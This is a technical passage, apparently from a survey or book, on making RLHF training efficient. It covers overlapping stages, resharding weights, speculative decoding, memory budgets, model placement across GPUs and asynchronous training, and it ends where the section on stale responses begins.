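A finished response can be scored while the rest of the batch is still being generated. RLHFuse, Zhong and colleagues' system, uses this to fill the idle time. When only a few responses are still being generated, it moves them onto a small number of GPUs, and the other GPUs start scoring the finished ones. Grouping the long responses hardly slows them, since a decoding step takes about as long for many responses as for one.

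In their tests, the best time to move the responses was when about 20% of the batch remained. Moving them too early overloads the GPUs that receive them, and moving them too late leaves less time for scoring.

Training can't start early in the same way. PPO divides the batch into smaller groups and updates the weights after each one, and those groups should be random samples of the whole batch. If training began with the responses that finished first, the first updates would use only short ones.

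RLHFuse therefore saves time in the training stage by running the policy and the critic together. Pipeline parallelism leaves GPUs idle while they wait for results from earlier layers. With N groups of layers and M portions of data, the idle share is

(N − 1) / (N − 1 + M)

With eight pipeline stages and eight micro-batches, GPUs are idle for 7/15 of the time, or about 47%. RLHFuse sends the critic's data through the GPUs in the opposite direction to the policy's, so each model's work fills the gaps left by the other's.

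Zhong and colleagues tested RLHFuse on 256 GPUs with Llama models of 13 to 65 billion weights, using a public Anthropic dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. The test used all four models of classic RLHF, unlike most recent tests of this kind. RLHFuse processed 2.5 to 3.7 times as many responses per second as DeepSpeed-Chat, and 1.4 to 2.4 times as many as a more advanced system called ReaLHF. Only the comparison between RLHFuse with and without overlapping measures the benefit of overlapping, and there the gain was 1.2 to 1.4 times.

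Overlapping the stages changes neither the responses nor the updates. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that overlapping removes waiting but not work, and that it raises peak memory use because several stages are active at once. The overlapped stages still can't all finish before the longest response does. The benefit is likely to be smaller when training uses no critic and a quick automatic check replaces the reward model.

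### Giving the last responses more GPUs

Splitting a model across more GPUs can speed up a single response, because each GPU has fewer weights to read. When Zhao and colleagues split their Llama model across eight GPUs instead of two, the time per token for one response fell from 15.37 to 9.64 milliseconds. But for 128 responses, the time per token rose from 24.41 to 30.87 milliseconds, because the GPUs spent more time exchanging results.

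| GPUs per copy of the model | One response | 128 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.37 ms per token | 24.41 ms per token |
| 8 | 9.64 ms per token | 30.87 ms per token |

No fixed arrangement of GPUs suits both the start and the end of generation. Zhao and colleagues' PAT system starts with several small groups of GPUs and merges them partway through. Before merging, it estimates how long the remaining responses would take under each arrangement, assuming they run to the maximum length, and adds the time needed to switch. The estimates rely on about ten minutes of measurements taken in advance.

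Switching requires redistributing the model's weights and the KV caches of unfinished responses. In one test, PAT switched in 5.5 seconds, while restarting the inference engine would have taken 59. At a saving of about 5.7 milliseconds per token, the 5.5 seconds are recovered after roughly 1,000 more tokens.

Whole iterations ran 1.05 to 1.27 times as fast with PAT as with verl on a single machine with eight A40s. The gains were larger on eight H100 GPUs, which have much faster connections. With responses limited to 24,000 tokens, generation time fell from 134.3 to 87.9 seconds. These times are averages over iterations in which at least one response reached the limit, so the gain would be smaller in iterations without a very long response.

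PAT changes only where the weights and caches are stored. The same policy generates every response to its natural end or the length limit, and the rewards and training algorithm do not change.

### Moving and stopping responses

TAILROLL also rearranges work during generation, but it moves individual responses. It checks every three seconds how busy each group of processors is, and can move a response from a busy group to a less busy one. The new group rebuilds the KV cache by reading the prompt and the text written so far. On the Huawei Ascend chips in the experiments, reading a token was about ten times faster than writing one, so moving a response of 2,000 tokens took about as long as writing 200.

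Moving other responses away from the longest one lets it finish sooner, but this can't help once it is the only one left. TAILROLL therefore stops some long responses early and leaves their unfinished text out of the training loss. In GRPO, each response is one of several to the same prompt, and TAILROLL stops one only if at least three of the others have finished. It also limits how many responses it stops in each iteration.

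On maths competition problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, generation normally took 645 seconds per iteration. Moving responses alone reduced this to 565 seconds, early stopping alone to 484, and both together to 493. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the full system reduced generation time by 34%.

Results were much weaker when the researchers replayed recorded workloads. On seven of these tests, idle time fell by between 21% and 72%, but total generation time changed by no more than 4% in either direction, because generation still could not finish until the longest response was complete.

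Unlike moving responses, stopping them early changes the training data. Hard problems often need long answers, so early stopping could remove useful examples of how to solve them. Gholipour and colleagues found no loss of reward in a 300-step run with the full system. On the maths problems, runs with early stopping alone ended with a higher reward than the baseline (0.823 against 0.779), but these runs lasted only 40 steps and used one random seed.

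The method became less effective when the researchers raised the limit on stopped responses from 5% to 10% of the largest number in progress. The reward fell to 0.758, and generation became 9% slower than with no stopping. They did not establish why. Another risk is the runaway length that Zhou and colleagues saw when they left unfinished responses out of PPO training.

The choice of which responses to stop also matters. The survey by Gholipour and colleagues describes ESPO, a system that stops responses that look likely to fail and treats them as failures in training. ESPO reduced the number of tokens generated by more than 20%, and the resulting model solved 46.3% of the problems on a maths test. A model trained with the same proportion of responses stopped at random solved 42.4%.

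Truncating every response at a fixed length raises similar problems. Grouping responses by predicted length removes no text, but it can still change training because batches of short responses tend to contain easier tasks.

### Checking several tokens at once

Speculative decoding speeds up the longest response without cutting it short. A source that needs less compute, often a small draft model, proposes the next few tokens. The policy checks them all in one forward pass, just as it processes a prompt. If it accepts three, it has produced several tokens instead of one while reading its weights only once.

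An acceptance rule ensures that the responses still follow the policy's own probabilities. If the policy gives a suggested token probability p and the draft model gives it q, the program accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). If it rejects the token, it picks a replacement from the tokens that the draft model considered less likely than the policy did.

For example, suppose the policy would write "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, but the draft model suggests "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%. The program accepts every "no" and three quarters of the "yes" suggestions, so 60% of the final outputs are "yes". It replaces the rejected "yes" suggestions with "no", which raises the share of "no" from 20% to 40%, the same as the policy's.

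*Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (Iso, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, using maths problems and 32 GPUs. One run started from a pretrained model and the other from a model that could already reason at length. The table shows the average seconds per iteration, excluding brief preparation steps.

| Stage | Pretrained, ordinary | Pretrained, speculative | Reasoning, ordinary | Reasoning, speculative |
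|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 100.0 | 56.6 | 133.6 | 87.0 |
| Recomputing log-probabilities | 17.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 18.1 |
| Training | 31.3 | 30.5 | 31.4 | 30.5 |
| Whole iteration | 151.2 | 107.5 | 185.3 | 137.4 |

Accuracy on a separate maths test rose at nearly the same rate with and without speculation. Iso and colleagues also give an upper limit on the speedup of the whole iteration:

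1 / (R/α + 1 − R)

R is generation's share of the time, and α is the average number of tokens produced per check. In the run from the pretrained model, R was 0.66 and α was 3.32, so the speedup could be at most about 1.86. The actual speedup was 1.41, because producing and checking the drafts also takes time.

Longer drafts can slow generation. Increasing the draft from three tokens to seven raised α to 5.06 in the same run, but the generation speedup fell from 1.77 to 1.21. In the run with the reasoning model, seven-token drafts made generation slower than ordinary decoding. So did drafts that copied likely continuations from earlier text, even though the policy accepted some of the tokens.

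Speculative decoding relies on spare arithmetic capacity. Checking four tokens for one response takes little more time than generating one token, but checking four for each of 100 responses takes as much arithmetic as generating one token for each of 400. In the earlier example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at roughly 150 responses. Speculative decoding is therefore best suited to small batches and the long tail.

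Several newer systems use this pattern. *Beat the long tail* (2025) describes a system that takes its drafts from earlier responses and allows longer drafts for long responses. The system reduced generation time by up to 50% with identical training curves. *BubbleSpec* (2026) proposes having GPUs prepare drafts for later iterations once they have finished their own responses.

Drafting is also harder in reinforcement learning than in an ordinary chatbot. *NgramRL* (2026) notes that training already fills the GPU's memory, leaving little room for a draft model, and that a fixed draft model becomes less accurate as the policy changes. Updating the draft model during training can help. Iso and colleagues found that updates raised the speedup from 1.51 to 1.63 for a draft model trained on general chat, but made almost no difference for one trained on the policy's own responses to the training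 prompts. The draft model for *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a model for scientific work, is updated throughout reinforcement learning.

### Scheduling agents

Agents use tools and work through many steps, which creates a different scheduling problem. While an agent waits for a program to run, the inference engine may delete the agent's KV cache to make room for another response. When the agent resumes, the engine has to reprocess the whole conversation, which may be tens of thousands of tokens long.

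*WAR* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines two remedies. When many agents are running, it preferentially sends each one to GPUs that still hold its cache. When few are running, it uses speculative decoding with drafts taken from earlier attempts. These attempts are a good source of drafts because agents often write similar code.

The system was tested on software engineering tasks with a 32-billion-weight Qwen model and 16 H100 GPUs, with eight attempts at each task. With batches of four tasks, speculation alone increased tokens written per second by 48%, while scheduling alone slightly reduced them. With batches of 64, speculation alone added only 5% and scheduling alone added 47%. Using both added 32% with batches of four and 63% with batches of 64, so speculation alone was better for batches of four.

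These changes don't alter the training algorithm, but poor scheduling can damage the data. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that shuts down if it sits idle too long, so WAR gives priority to agents whose sandboxes are about to shut down. When Xu and colleagues removed this rule, generation took 47% less time with batches of 64, but only because many attempts ended early and the agents wrote 41% fewer tokens.

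### Comparing the speedups

The table shows each system's speedup over the baseline its developers chose, both for generation and for the whole iteration. The figures for PAT and TAILROLL come from their most favourable tests of complete iterations.

| System | Baseline | Generation | Whole iteration | Changes the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFuse | Same system without overlapping | 1.2–1.6, including scoring | 1.2–1.4 | No |
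| PAT | verl | 1.5 | 1.4 | No |
| TAILROLL | AReaL, an open-source framework | 1.5 | 1.3 | Yes, when it stops responses |
| Speculative decoding (Iso and colleagues) | Same system without drafts | 1.5–1.8 | 1.35–1.41 | No |
| WAR | verl | Up to 1.6 | Not given | Only if sandboxes expire |

These numbers can't be used to rank the systems, because the tests used different models, hardware and response lengths. Changing only the baseline moved RLHFuse's result from 1.2 to 3.7. All the results come from the systems' developers.

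Developers cannot multiply the gains from these methods together, because several of them recover the same idle time. When Iso and colleagues added speculative decoding to a system that already overlapped generation with training, the whole iteration ran only 1.24 times as fast.

Running speed is also a poor measure of how efficiently a model learns. Gholipour and colleagues surveyed 80 methods and found only 12 with reported improvements in both running speed and the amount of generation the model needed to learn. They recommend comparing methods by the processor time needed to reach a given level of quality. If a method makes each iteration 1.3 times as fast but needs 1.4 times as many iterations, training takes about 8% longer.

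## Fitting the models into memory and moving weights between stages

Many RLHF experiments use GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and four models of even modest size need several times that. Developers therefore spread each model over several GPUs. The best way to divide a model for training usually works poorly for generation, so many systems have to move the policy's weights in every iteration.

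### Counting the bytes

A forward pass needs little more memory than the weights, which take two bytes each. Training needs about eight times as much. It usually runs in mixed precision, where GPUs calculate with two-byte numbers but keep a four-byte copy of each weight, because rounding can erase a small update to a two-byte number. The Adam optimizer also keeps two running averages for every weight.

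| Stored for each weight in training | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight used in calculations | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 |
| More exact copy of the weight | 4 |
| Adam's average of past gradients | 4 |
| Adam's average of past squared gradients | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

Sheng and colleagues keep gradients at four bytes per parameter, which would raise the total from 16 to 18. At 16 bytes per parameter for a model in training and two for a frozen one, four models of equal size need the following amounts of memory, in gigabytes.

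| Model | 7 billion weights each | 70 billion weights each |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 112 | 1,120 |
| Critic | 112 | 1,120 |
| Reference model | 14 | 140 |
| Reward model | 14 | 140 |
| All four | 252 | 2,520 |
| SFT, for comparison | 112 | 1,120 |

At the larger size, RLHF needs at least 32 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, compared with 14 for SFT. The critic accounts for 80% of the extra memory because it is trained too. A smaller critic narrows the gap. By the same count, InstructGPT's 175-billion-weight policy and reference model, together with a reward model and critic of 6 billion weights each, would have taken 3,258 gigabytes, only 16% more than SFT on the policy alone.

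These totals leave out the KV cache and the activations, which are intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Activations can be enormous. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *ReaL*, give an example from Llama 3, whose vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. The model outputs a number for every token in the vocabulary at every position, so a batch of 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens produces

128,000 × 512 × 2,048 × 2 bytes ≈ 268 gigabytes

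Because of this, the team could train a 70-billion-weight policy only alongside a 13-billion-weight critic, even with 128 GPUs.

Mei and colleagues also separate static memory, which a model in training occupies for the whole run, from active memory, which it needs for only part of an iteration. Gradients and Adam's data are static and take up 14 of the 16 bytes per weight. The other two bytes hold the weight itself, which the system can move. When a 70-billion-weight policy switches from training to generation, the system therefore has to move up to 140 gigabytes, and the other 980 can stay in place.

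### Making the models fit

Plain data parallelism wastes memory because every copy of a model stores the same weights, gradients and Adam data. The Zero Redundancy Optimizer (ZeRO), part of Microsoft's DeepSpeed library, stores only a share of this data on each GPU. Its fullest form, ZeRO-3, reduces the memory needed to train a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs from 112 gigabytes per GPU to 14. But each GPU then has to collect every layer's weights from the others just before using them. This works well enough in training, where a layer processes thousands of tokens at once. In decoding, the GPUs would have to collect the whole model again for every new token.

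Offloading moves data from GPU memory to the computer's main memory, which is larger but slower to access. Hu and colleagues offload the Adam optimizer's data, which frees up to 84 of the 112 gigabytes needed to train a 7-billion-weight model and leaves room for larger batches. They list four RTX 4090s, consumer GPUs with 96 gigabytes in total, as enough to run PPO at this size.

Frozen models are good candidates for offloading because they are idle for most of an iteration. Nvidia's *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) runs the policy and the reference model, which are the same network with different weights, as one job. It keeps the reference weights in main memory and swaps them in when needed. It does the same with the critic and the reward model.

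Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves most of the training memory by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added alongside them. Shen and colleagues applied it to a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, training only 89 million new ones. The minimum number of GPUs fell from 32 to 8, and each GPU processed examples five times as fast. The model scored 7.43 on a test of chat quality, against 7.54 with full training, a difference within the test's noise. However, the experiment used SteerLM, a supervised method, so it doesn't show that LoRA would work equally well with PPO. Hu and colleagues warn that both LoRA and merging the policy and critic into one network can reduce quality. Merging them also prevents the critic from starting as a copy of the reward model.

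### Sharing GPUs or separating the models

Colocated models run in turn on the same GPUs. Every GPU can then be used for generation, but switching between models takes time, and all the models must share memory. Disaggregated models run on separate groups of GPUs, so the policy and the critic can train at the same time, but the critic's GPUs are idle while the policy generates text. Sheng and colleagues describe one arrangement in which the GPUs for the policy and critic are idle a third of the time.

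Four models can be assigned to groups of GPUs in 15 ways. The models can all share one group (one way), be divided between two groups (seven ways) or among three (six ways), or each have their own group (one way). Developers then have to decide how many GPUs each group gets.

Whether to colocate or separate the models depends on how much extra GPUs speed up each task. Suppose that, on 16 GPUs, generation takes 60 seconds and training takes 20 seconds each for the policy and the critic. Colocated models then need 100 seconds in total, excluding scoring. The alternative is to give the policy and the critic eight GPUs each and train them at the same time. If halving the GPUs doubles the time for every task, generation takes 120 seconds and training takes 40, for a total of 160. If halving them makes each task only 1.2 times as long, the total is 72 + 24 = 96 seconds, so separating the models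 is faster.

In tests by Sheng and colleagues with four models of equal size and a fixed batch, placing all the models on the same GPUs was fastest on clusters of 16 to 64 GPUs. On larger clusters, where each GPU had less work, placing the models on separate GPUs was faster. For models with 13 billion weights on 128 GPUs, the fastest plan used 64 GPUs for the policy, 32 for the critic and 16 for each of the two frozen models.

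### Four early designs

The main open-source systems of 2023 and 2024 made different choices.

| System | Placement | How the policy moves from training to generation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat (Microsoft, 2023) | All models share all GPUs | The same GPUs switch from ZeRO-3 to tensor parallelism |
| OpenRLHF (2024) | Separate groups, including one for generation | Training GPUs send weights to a second copy in vLLM |
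| NeMo-Aligner (Nvidia, 2024) | Policy with reference model, critic with reward model | The same GPUs switch to tensor parallelism and refresh an inference engine |
| ReaLHF (2024) | A separate choice for every task | The system sends weights to whichever GPUs the next task uses |

DeepSpeed-Chat keeps every GPU busy but leaves little spare memory. Hu and colleagues tuned it as well as they could for models with 70 billion weights on 32 GPUs and had to offload the two frozen models. Scoring the responses to 1,024 prompts then took 2,013 seconds, compared with 323 for OpenRLHF. Generation, training and weight transfer were also slower, and the whole job took 10,407 seconds, compared with 4,489. Both systems might have performed better on a larger cluster, where memory would be less scarce.

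Shen and colleagues measured how much each part of NeMo-Aligner's design speeds up training. With a policy and critic of 70 billion weights on 96 GPUs, one iteration took 53.7 seconds. It took 6.9 times as long without the inference engine, 3.9 times as long when the weights stayed split across GPUs for generation as they were for training, and 1.5 times as long when the policy and critic jobs had to wait for each other's replies.

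The system also ran PPO on a Llama model with 405 billion weights, using 1,008 GPUs. The weights take up 810 gigabytes and a machine with eight GPUs holds 640, so generation had to use pipeline parallelism across machines. Generation took 140 of the iteration's 165 seconds.

Mei and colleagues' system, ReaLHF, treats an iteration as six tasks: generation, three scoring passes and two training jobs. It can choose different GPUs for each task and a different way to split the work across them. On 64 GPUs, every task has more than 500 options, which makes over 10¹⁶ possible plans, so ReaLHF uses a random search. It starts with the fastest option for each task taken alone, then repeatedly changes one task's option and estimates the new total time. It always accepts a faster plan and sometimes accepts a slower one, which helps it escape plans that no single change would improve. It heavily penalizes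 plans that would run out of memory.

Each estimate takes less than a thousandth of a second because ReaLHF times individual layers in advance and adds up the results. The estimates were within 25% of the real times and ranked the plans correctly. For a policy and critic of 7 billion weights each, the search produced a plan that trained them at the same time on separate GPUs. For a policy of 70 billion weights and a critic of 7 billion, the plan trained them one after the other on all the GPUs, since the smaller model would otherwise have finished early and left its GPUs idle.

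ReaLHF processed up to 3.58 times as much text per second as competing systems. But its plans depend on predictable response lengths, and responses often get longer as a reasoning model trains.

The successors of these systems have moved away from a single fixed placement. *WeChat-YATT* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenRLHF's open-source version now colocates all its models, the opposite of its original design. Members of the ReaLHF team later built AReaL, which separates generation from training and lets the two run at once on different versions of the policy. In 2026, researchers often compare new systems with verl, which lets developers choose the placement.

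### One controller between models, many within each

Verl began as HybridFlow, a system that Sheng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance presented at the EuroSys conference in 2025. It aims to make RLHF easier to program as well as faster to run.

A controller is a program that gives processors their instructions. Older reinforcement learning frameworks use a single controller, which makes an algorithm easy to write and change. But a large language model involves so many small operations that sending them all from a single controller to hundreds of GPUs causes long delays. Systems for training language models therefore run a controller on every GPU. Each one handles its own part of the work and needs few instructions.

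Early RLHF systems extended this second approach to all four models, which made the models' programs depend closely on each other. For example, the policy's program had to send its responses at the same point where the reward model's program was written to receive them. Changing one model's role therefore meant rewriting the other models' programs.

HybridFlow uses both approaches. A single controller coordinates the models, which takes only a few instructions per iteration, while each model's GPUs run their own controllers for the calculations within that model. When one model needs another's output, the central controller sends the data's location, and the GPUs transfer the data directly between themselves. Developers assign each operation one of eight ready-made rules for dividing its input and gathering its output.

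PPO's main loop takes eight lines of code in this system. Safe-RLHF, a variant with an additional model that scores safety, needs five more. To switch to ReMax, a method without a critic, a developer deletes the critic's lines and adds a second call to generate responses.

### Changing the split between training and generation

Training splits a model across many GPUs because gradients and Adam's optimizer state take up memory alongside the weights. Generation needs only the weights and the KV cache, so fewer GPUs can hold a copy. Those GPUs spend less time exchanging results, and the rest can hold more copies that work on other prompts. Sheng and colleagues tested this on 16 GPUs with a 7-billion-parameter model that was split across eight GPUs for training. Splitting it across two for generation, instead of eight, cut generation time by 60%.

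Changing the split is called resharding. Suppose four GPUs each hold a quarter of the weights during training, and generation will use two copies, each divided between two GPUs. Under the usual numbering, GPUs 1 and 2 form one copy, and GPUs 3 and 4 form the other. GPU 2 holds the second quarter during training but must hold the second half for generation, so it has to fetch all of that half and also keep its old quarter for the next round of training.

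HybridFlow pairs GPU 1 with GPU 3, and GPU 2 with GPU 4. GPUs 1 and 2 now both need the first half of the weights. Each already holds one of the two quarters in that half and fetches the other from its neighbour, so no GPU stores weights it won't use.

The amount of data that each GPU receives follows from these formulas:

DeepSpeed-Chat: M × (tpd − 1) / tpd

HybridFlow: M × (tp − t_g·p_g) / (t_g·p_g·tp)

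M is the size of the weights. The letters t, p and d are the sizes of the tensor, pipeline and data parallelism in training, and t_g and p_g are the tensor and pipeline sizes in generation. Take a 70-billion-weight model, so that M is 140 gigabytes. Let training use a tensor size of 8 and two copies (d = 2), let generation use a tensor size of 2, and leave out pipeline parallelism (p = p_g = 1). Then

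DeepSpeed-Chat: 140 × 15/16 ≈ 131 gigabytes

HybridFlow: 140 × 6/16 = 52.5 gigabytes

The second result is easy to check. Each GPU needs half the model, or 70 gigabytes, and already holds an eighth, or 17.5.

| Method | Received by each GPU | Peak memory for weights | Unused weights kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat | 131.25 GB | 140 GB | 8.75 GB |
| HybridFlow with the usual numbering | 122.5 GB | 140 GB | 17.5 GB |
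| HybridFlow | 52.5 GB | 70 GB | 0 |

The peak of 140 gigabytes would not fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU, so the older methods have to collect the model a few layers at a time. Even 70 gigabytes would leave little room for the KV cache. With a tensor-parallel size of 4 during generation, each GPU would need 35 gigabytes of weights and fetch only 17.5.

### HybridFlow's results

HybridFlow also chooses the placement automatically. For each of the 15 placements, its mapping program finds the smallest number of GPUs that gives each group enough memory, then tries every way of dividing the remaining GPUs among the groups. A simulator estimates the fastest split for each model. Within a stage, the program adds up the times of models that share GPUs and takes the slowest group's total. It then adds up the stage times and picks the fastest plan. The search takes up to half an hour, which is short compared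 with a training run lasting days.

Sheng and colleagues compared HybridFlow with three other systems on up to 128 GPUs, using Llama models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Across the algorithms they tested, HybridFlow processed 1.53 to 20.57 times as many tokens per second as the other systems. The table gives the results for PPO.

| Baseline | Average speedup | Largest speedup |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat | 3.67 | 7.84 |
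| OpenRLHF | 3.25 | 5.93 |
| NeMo-Aligner | 12.52 | 20.57 |

HybridFlow's largest speedups are due more to the old version of NeMo-Aligner it was compared with than to its own design. That version had no KV cache and spent up to 81% of its time on generation. Nvidia's researchers later found that their inference engine made whole iterations 6.9 times as fast. If the same gain applied here, HybridFlow's average speedup over NeMo-Aligner would fall from 12.52 times to about 1.8 times.

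All responses in these tests were 1,024 tokens long, which made the comparison fairer to systems that can't refill a batch but removed the long tail of response lengths. The OpenRLHF figures come from an early version, 0.2.5, and may not hold for later ones. HybridFlow's programming model and resharding method will probably matter for longer than these comparisons, because they don't depend on the weaknesses of other systems.

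### How long the weights take to move

When training and generation run on separate GPUs, an iteration can't start until the generation GPUs have the new weights. Sheng and colleagues, citing the OpenRLHF project, report that moving the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-weight policy took up to 36.4% of an iteration. The stage times Hu and colleagues published for OpenRLHF at this size give a much lower share, 112 of 4,489 seconds, or about 2.5%. In the same test, resharding in DeepSpeed-Chat took 11%.

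Batch size can explain large differences of this kind. Moving the weights takes about the same time whether the policy then generates a hundred responses or a thousand. Shen and colleagues ran the same 70-billion-weight model on 192 GPUs with two batch sizes. Refreshing the inference engine took 2.3 of 29.8 seconds (8%) with 128 responses per batch, and 2.2 of 190.4 seconds (1%) with 1,024. The engine ran on the same GPUs that had trained the policy, so transfers between separate groups of GPUs could take longer.

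Transfer time also depends on the network. The machines in Sheng and colleagues' tests exchanged data at 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) per second, so the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-weight model should cross one such link in 5.6 seconds. Their results imply that OpenRLHF needed up to 88 seconds to pass on these weights and that HybridFlow needed about 10. Much of the delay in OpenRLHF, the older system, therefore came from how it organised the transfer. A figure like 36.4% should be read as a sign of small batches and inefficient transfers, since well-organised systems can bring the share down to a few per cent.

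### Comparison with pretraining, serving and older reinforcement learning

Classic RLHF is unusual in combining three engineering problems that also occur separately elsewhere. Pretraining spreads huge models over thousands of GPUs, companies that serve chatbots have to manage decoding and KV caches, and reinforcement learning alternated between collecting data and training long before language models.

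| Type of work | Models | Tasks | New weights for generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | One large | Training | Not needed |
| Serving | One large | Generation | Only when the company changes the model |
| Older reinforcement learning | A few small | Both | Often, but at most a few hundred megabytes |
| Classic RLHF | Four large | Both, plus scoring | Every iteration, 140 gigabytes for 70 billion weights |

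Pretraining is a far bigger job than RLHF, but it repeats one task on one model, so engineers can find a good split and keep it. Mei and colleagues compared ReaLHF's plans with a typical pretraining split applied to all four RLHF models. ReaLHF's plans processed 54% more text per second on average, and 81% more when sequences reached 8,192 tokens. Part of the gain came from a faster way of launching operations during generation rather than from the split.

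A company serving a chatbot can prepare its inference engine once and use it for weeks, but RLHF changes the weights after every batch. When Shen and colleagues rebuilt the engine each time instead of updating it in place, iterations took 3.2 times as long. A popular chatbot also receives new requests constantly, so its batches rarely shrink to a few long responses.

Older reinforcement learning is the closest match to RLHF in structure, and its processors also sat idle while one stage waited for another. But Sheng and colleagues note that the earlier frameworks handled networks of at most hundreds of megabytes. A 200-megabyte network takes 8 milliseconds to copy at 25 gigabytes per second, and any modern GPU can hold several of them, so neither placement nor resharding mattered much.

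RLHF is therefore unusually hard to run in its classic version, which uses four large models. A smaller critic makes it easier, and a method that needs only one or two large models has much less to fit into memory and to schedule.

### Newer designs

Recent systems mostly try to avoid choosing permanently between sharing GPUs and separating the models. They also handle workloads that early designers did not expect, such as images, very long responses, and reward models that write out a judgement before giving a score.

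A single controller can run out of memory when prompts contain images. In *G-Core*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a batch of 1,024 samples with 32 high-resolution images each, which takes up at least 768 gigabytes. A controller machine might have 2,048 gigabytes, but buffers for swapping models typically use half of that, leaving too little for a second copy of the images. G-Core, which Tencent uses to train models for its WeChat app, splits the data among several controllers. The researchers found that this was not a great burden for experienced programmers, though Sheng and colleagues think it is.

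G-Core also mixes the two kinds of placement within an iteration. During generation and scoring, the policy and a reward model that generates text run on separate GPUs. Training then uses all the GPUs. The system monitors how busy each group is and moves GPUs to the busier one, because response lengths change unpredictably during a run.

Loading time matters most when the system rejects responses and generates more, as some algorithms do when every answer to a prompt gets the same score. Loading a 32-billion-weight model takes 30 to 60 seconds, which is minor if it happens once per iteration but adds up when the policy and the reward model keep alternating. In tests of WeChat-YATT, a closely related Tencent system, Wu and colleagues varied the share of rejected responses from 10% to 40%. Keeping the two models on separate GPUs reduced the time for generation and scoring by 16% to 24% compared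 with full colocation.

The same team found that colocation can be much faster when nothing needs repeating. With a 3-billion-weight policy and a 1.5-billion-weight reward model, WeChat-YATT with full colocation took 59% less time than verl. At the time, verl could run such a reward model only as an outside service, so under verl each model had eight GPUs, while under WeChat-YATT both could use all 16. With a 72-billion-weight reward model and a small policy, the time saved fell to 20%, partly because the large model took so long to load.

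Running generation and training on separate GPUs works better when responses are long. In *RLinf*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics with sequences of up to 28,672 tokens, and separation was 1.17 to 1.21 times as fast as colocation. With a 7-billion-weight model, reducing the GPUs for generation from 64 to 40 made that stage only 14% longer, because its duration depended mainly on the slowest responses. Meanwhile, the other 24 GPUs processed finished responses.

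RLinf chooses between the two placements by measuring each task and repeatedly dividing the workflow in two. If the two parts share GPUs, their times add up, along with the time for swapping. If they run on separate GPUs, the system passes work along in portions and estimates the time as

T_first + (M/m − 1) × T_slowest

The estimated time for a pipelined batch is T_first + (M/m − 1) × T_slowest, where M is the batch size, m is the portion size, T_first is the time to fill and empty the pipeline, and T_slowest is the slower part's time per portion. For a batch of 512 in portions of 64, with a T_first of 30 seconds and a T_slowest of 10 seconds, this gives 30 + 7 × 10 = 100 seconds. In mathematics tests, RLinf was 1.10 to 1.58 times as fast as verl. The tests used automatic checks instead of a reward model and had no critic, so the speedup for classic RLHF might be larger or smaller.

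*RLHFless* (Wei, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost of idle GPUs with serverless computing, in which workers start on demand and the user pays only for the time they run. Before each iteration, the system predicts each response's length from earlier passes through the same prompts. It puts prompts with similar predicted lengths on the same worker, so that workers with short responses can finish and shut down early. It then chooses the number of workers by weighing estimated time against estimated cost.

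RLHFless also processes each shared prompt once and passes the KV cache to the other workers. Repeating that work took about 22% of GPU time in a test with four responses per prompt. Compared with a system based on verl, RLHFless was up to 1.35 times as fast and used up to 44.8% less GPU time.

The savings depend on other jobs using the GPUs that RLHFless releases, so a laboratory with its own cluster and nothing else to run would gain less. The team tested the system on 16 GPUs with models of 3 to 7 billion weights and simulated larger ones. Adding workers also means sending more copies of the policy's weights, which delays generation. To hide some of this delay, RLHFless assigns the responses it expects to be longest to the GPUs that have just trained the policy, which can start generating before the other workers receive the new weights.

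## Training on responses written by an older version of the model

Most of the systems described so far are synchronous. They generate a batch, train on it, and only then start the next batch with the new weights. Asynchronous training removes much of the waiting by continuing to generate while the training program updates the weights, but some of the training data then comes from an older policy.

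### Three ways to schedule a run

Suppose generation and training run on separate groups of GPUs. The table shows what each group does in the first four periods of three kinds of run. The starting policy is v0, and each training step produces the next version.

| Run | GPUs | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | Generation | Batch 1 with v0 | Idle | Batch 2 with v1 | Idle |
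| Synchronous | Training | Idle | Batch 1, makes v1 | Idle | Batch 2, makes v2 |
| One step behind | Generation | Batch 1 with v0 | Batch 2 with v0 | Batch 3 with v1 | Batch 4 with v2 |
| One step behind | Training | Idle | Batch 1, makes v1 | Batch 2, makes v2 | Batch 3, makes v3 |
| Fully asynchronous | Generation | Responses with v0 | Responses with v0 | Responses with v1 | Responses with v2 |
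| Fully asynchronous | Training | Idle | Any finished responses, makes v1 | Any finished responses, makes v2 | Any finished responses, makes v3 |

A run that stays one step behind keeps both groups busy, but each period still lasts as long as the longest response in the batch. A fully asynchronous run trains on whichever responses have finished and lets the long ones continue into later periods. Suppose the longest response takes 60 seconds, training takes 40, and the generation GPUs complete a batch's worth of responses every 40 seconds on average. An iteration then takes 100 seconds in the synchronous run, 60 in the run that is one step behind and 40 in the fully asynchronous one. (A synchronous system that shared all the GPUs between both stages would narrow the gap.)

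Staleness is the number of weight updates between the policy that wrote a response and the policy being trained on it. In the fully asynchronous run, a long response might start in period 1 and finish in period 4. The program trains on it in period 5, when the policy is v3, so the response's earliest tokens have a staleness of 3. Published staleness figures may not be comparable, because some researchers count single updates and others count training steps that contain several updates each.

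Lambert points out that tolerating stale data would also make it easier to spread a run over several data centres, because the generation GPUs would need new weights less often.

### Why old responses are hard to correct for

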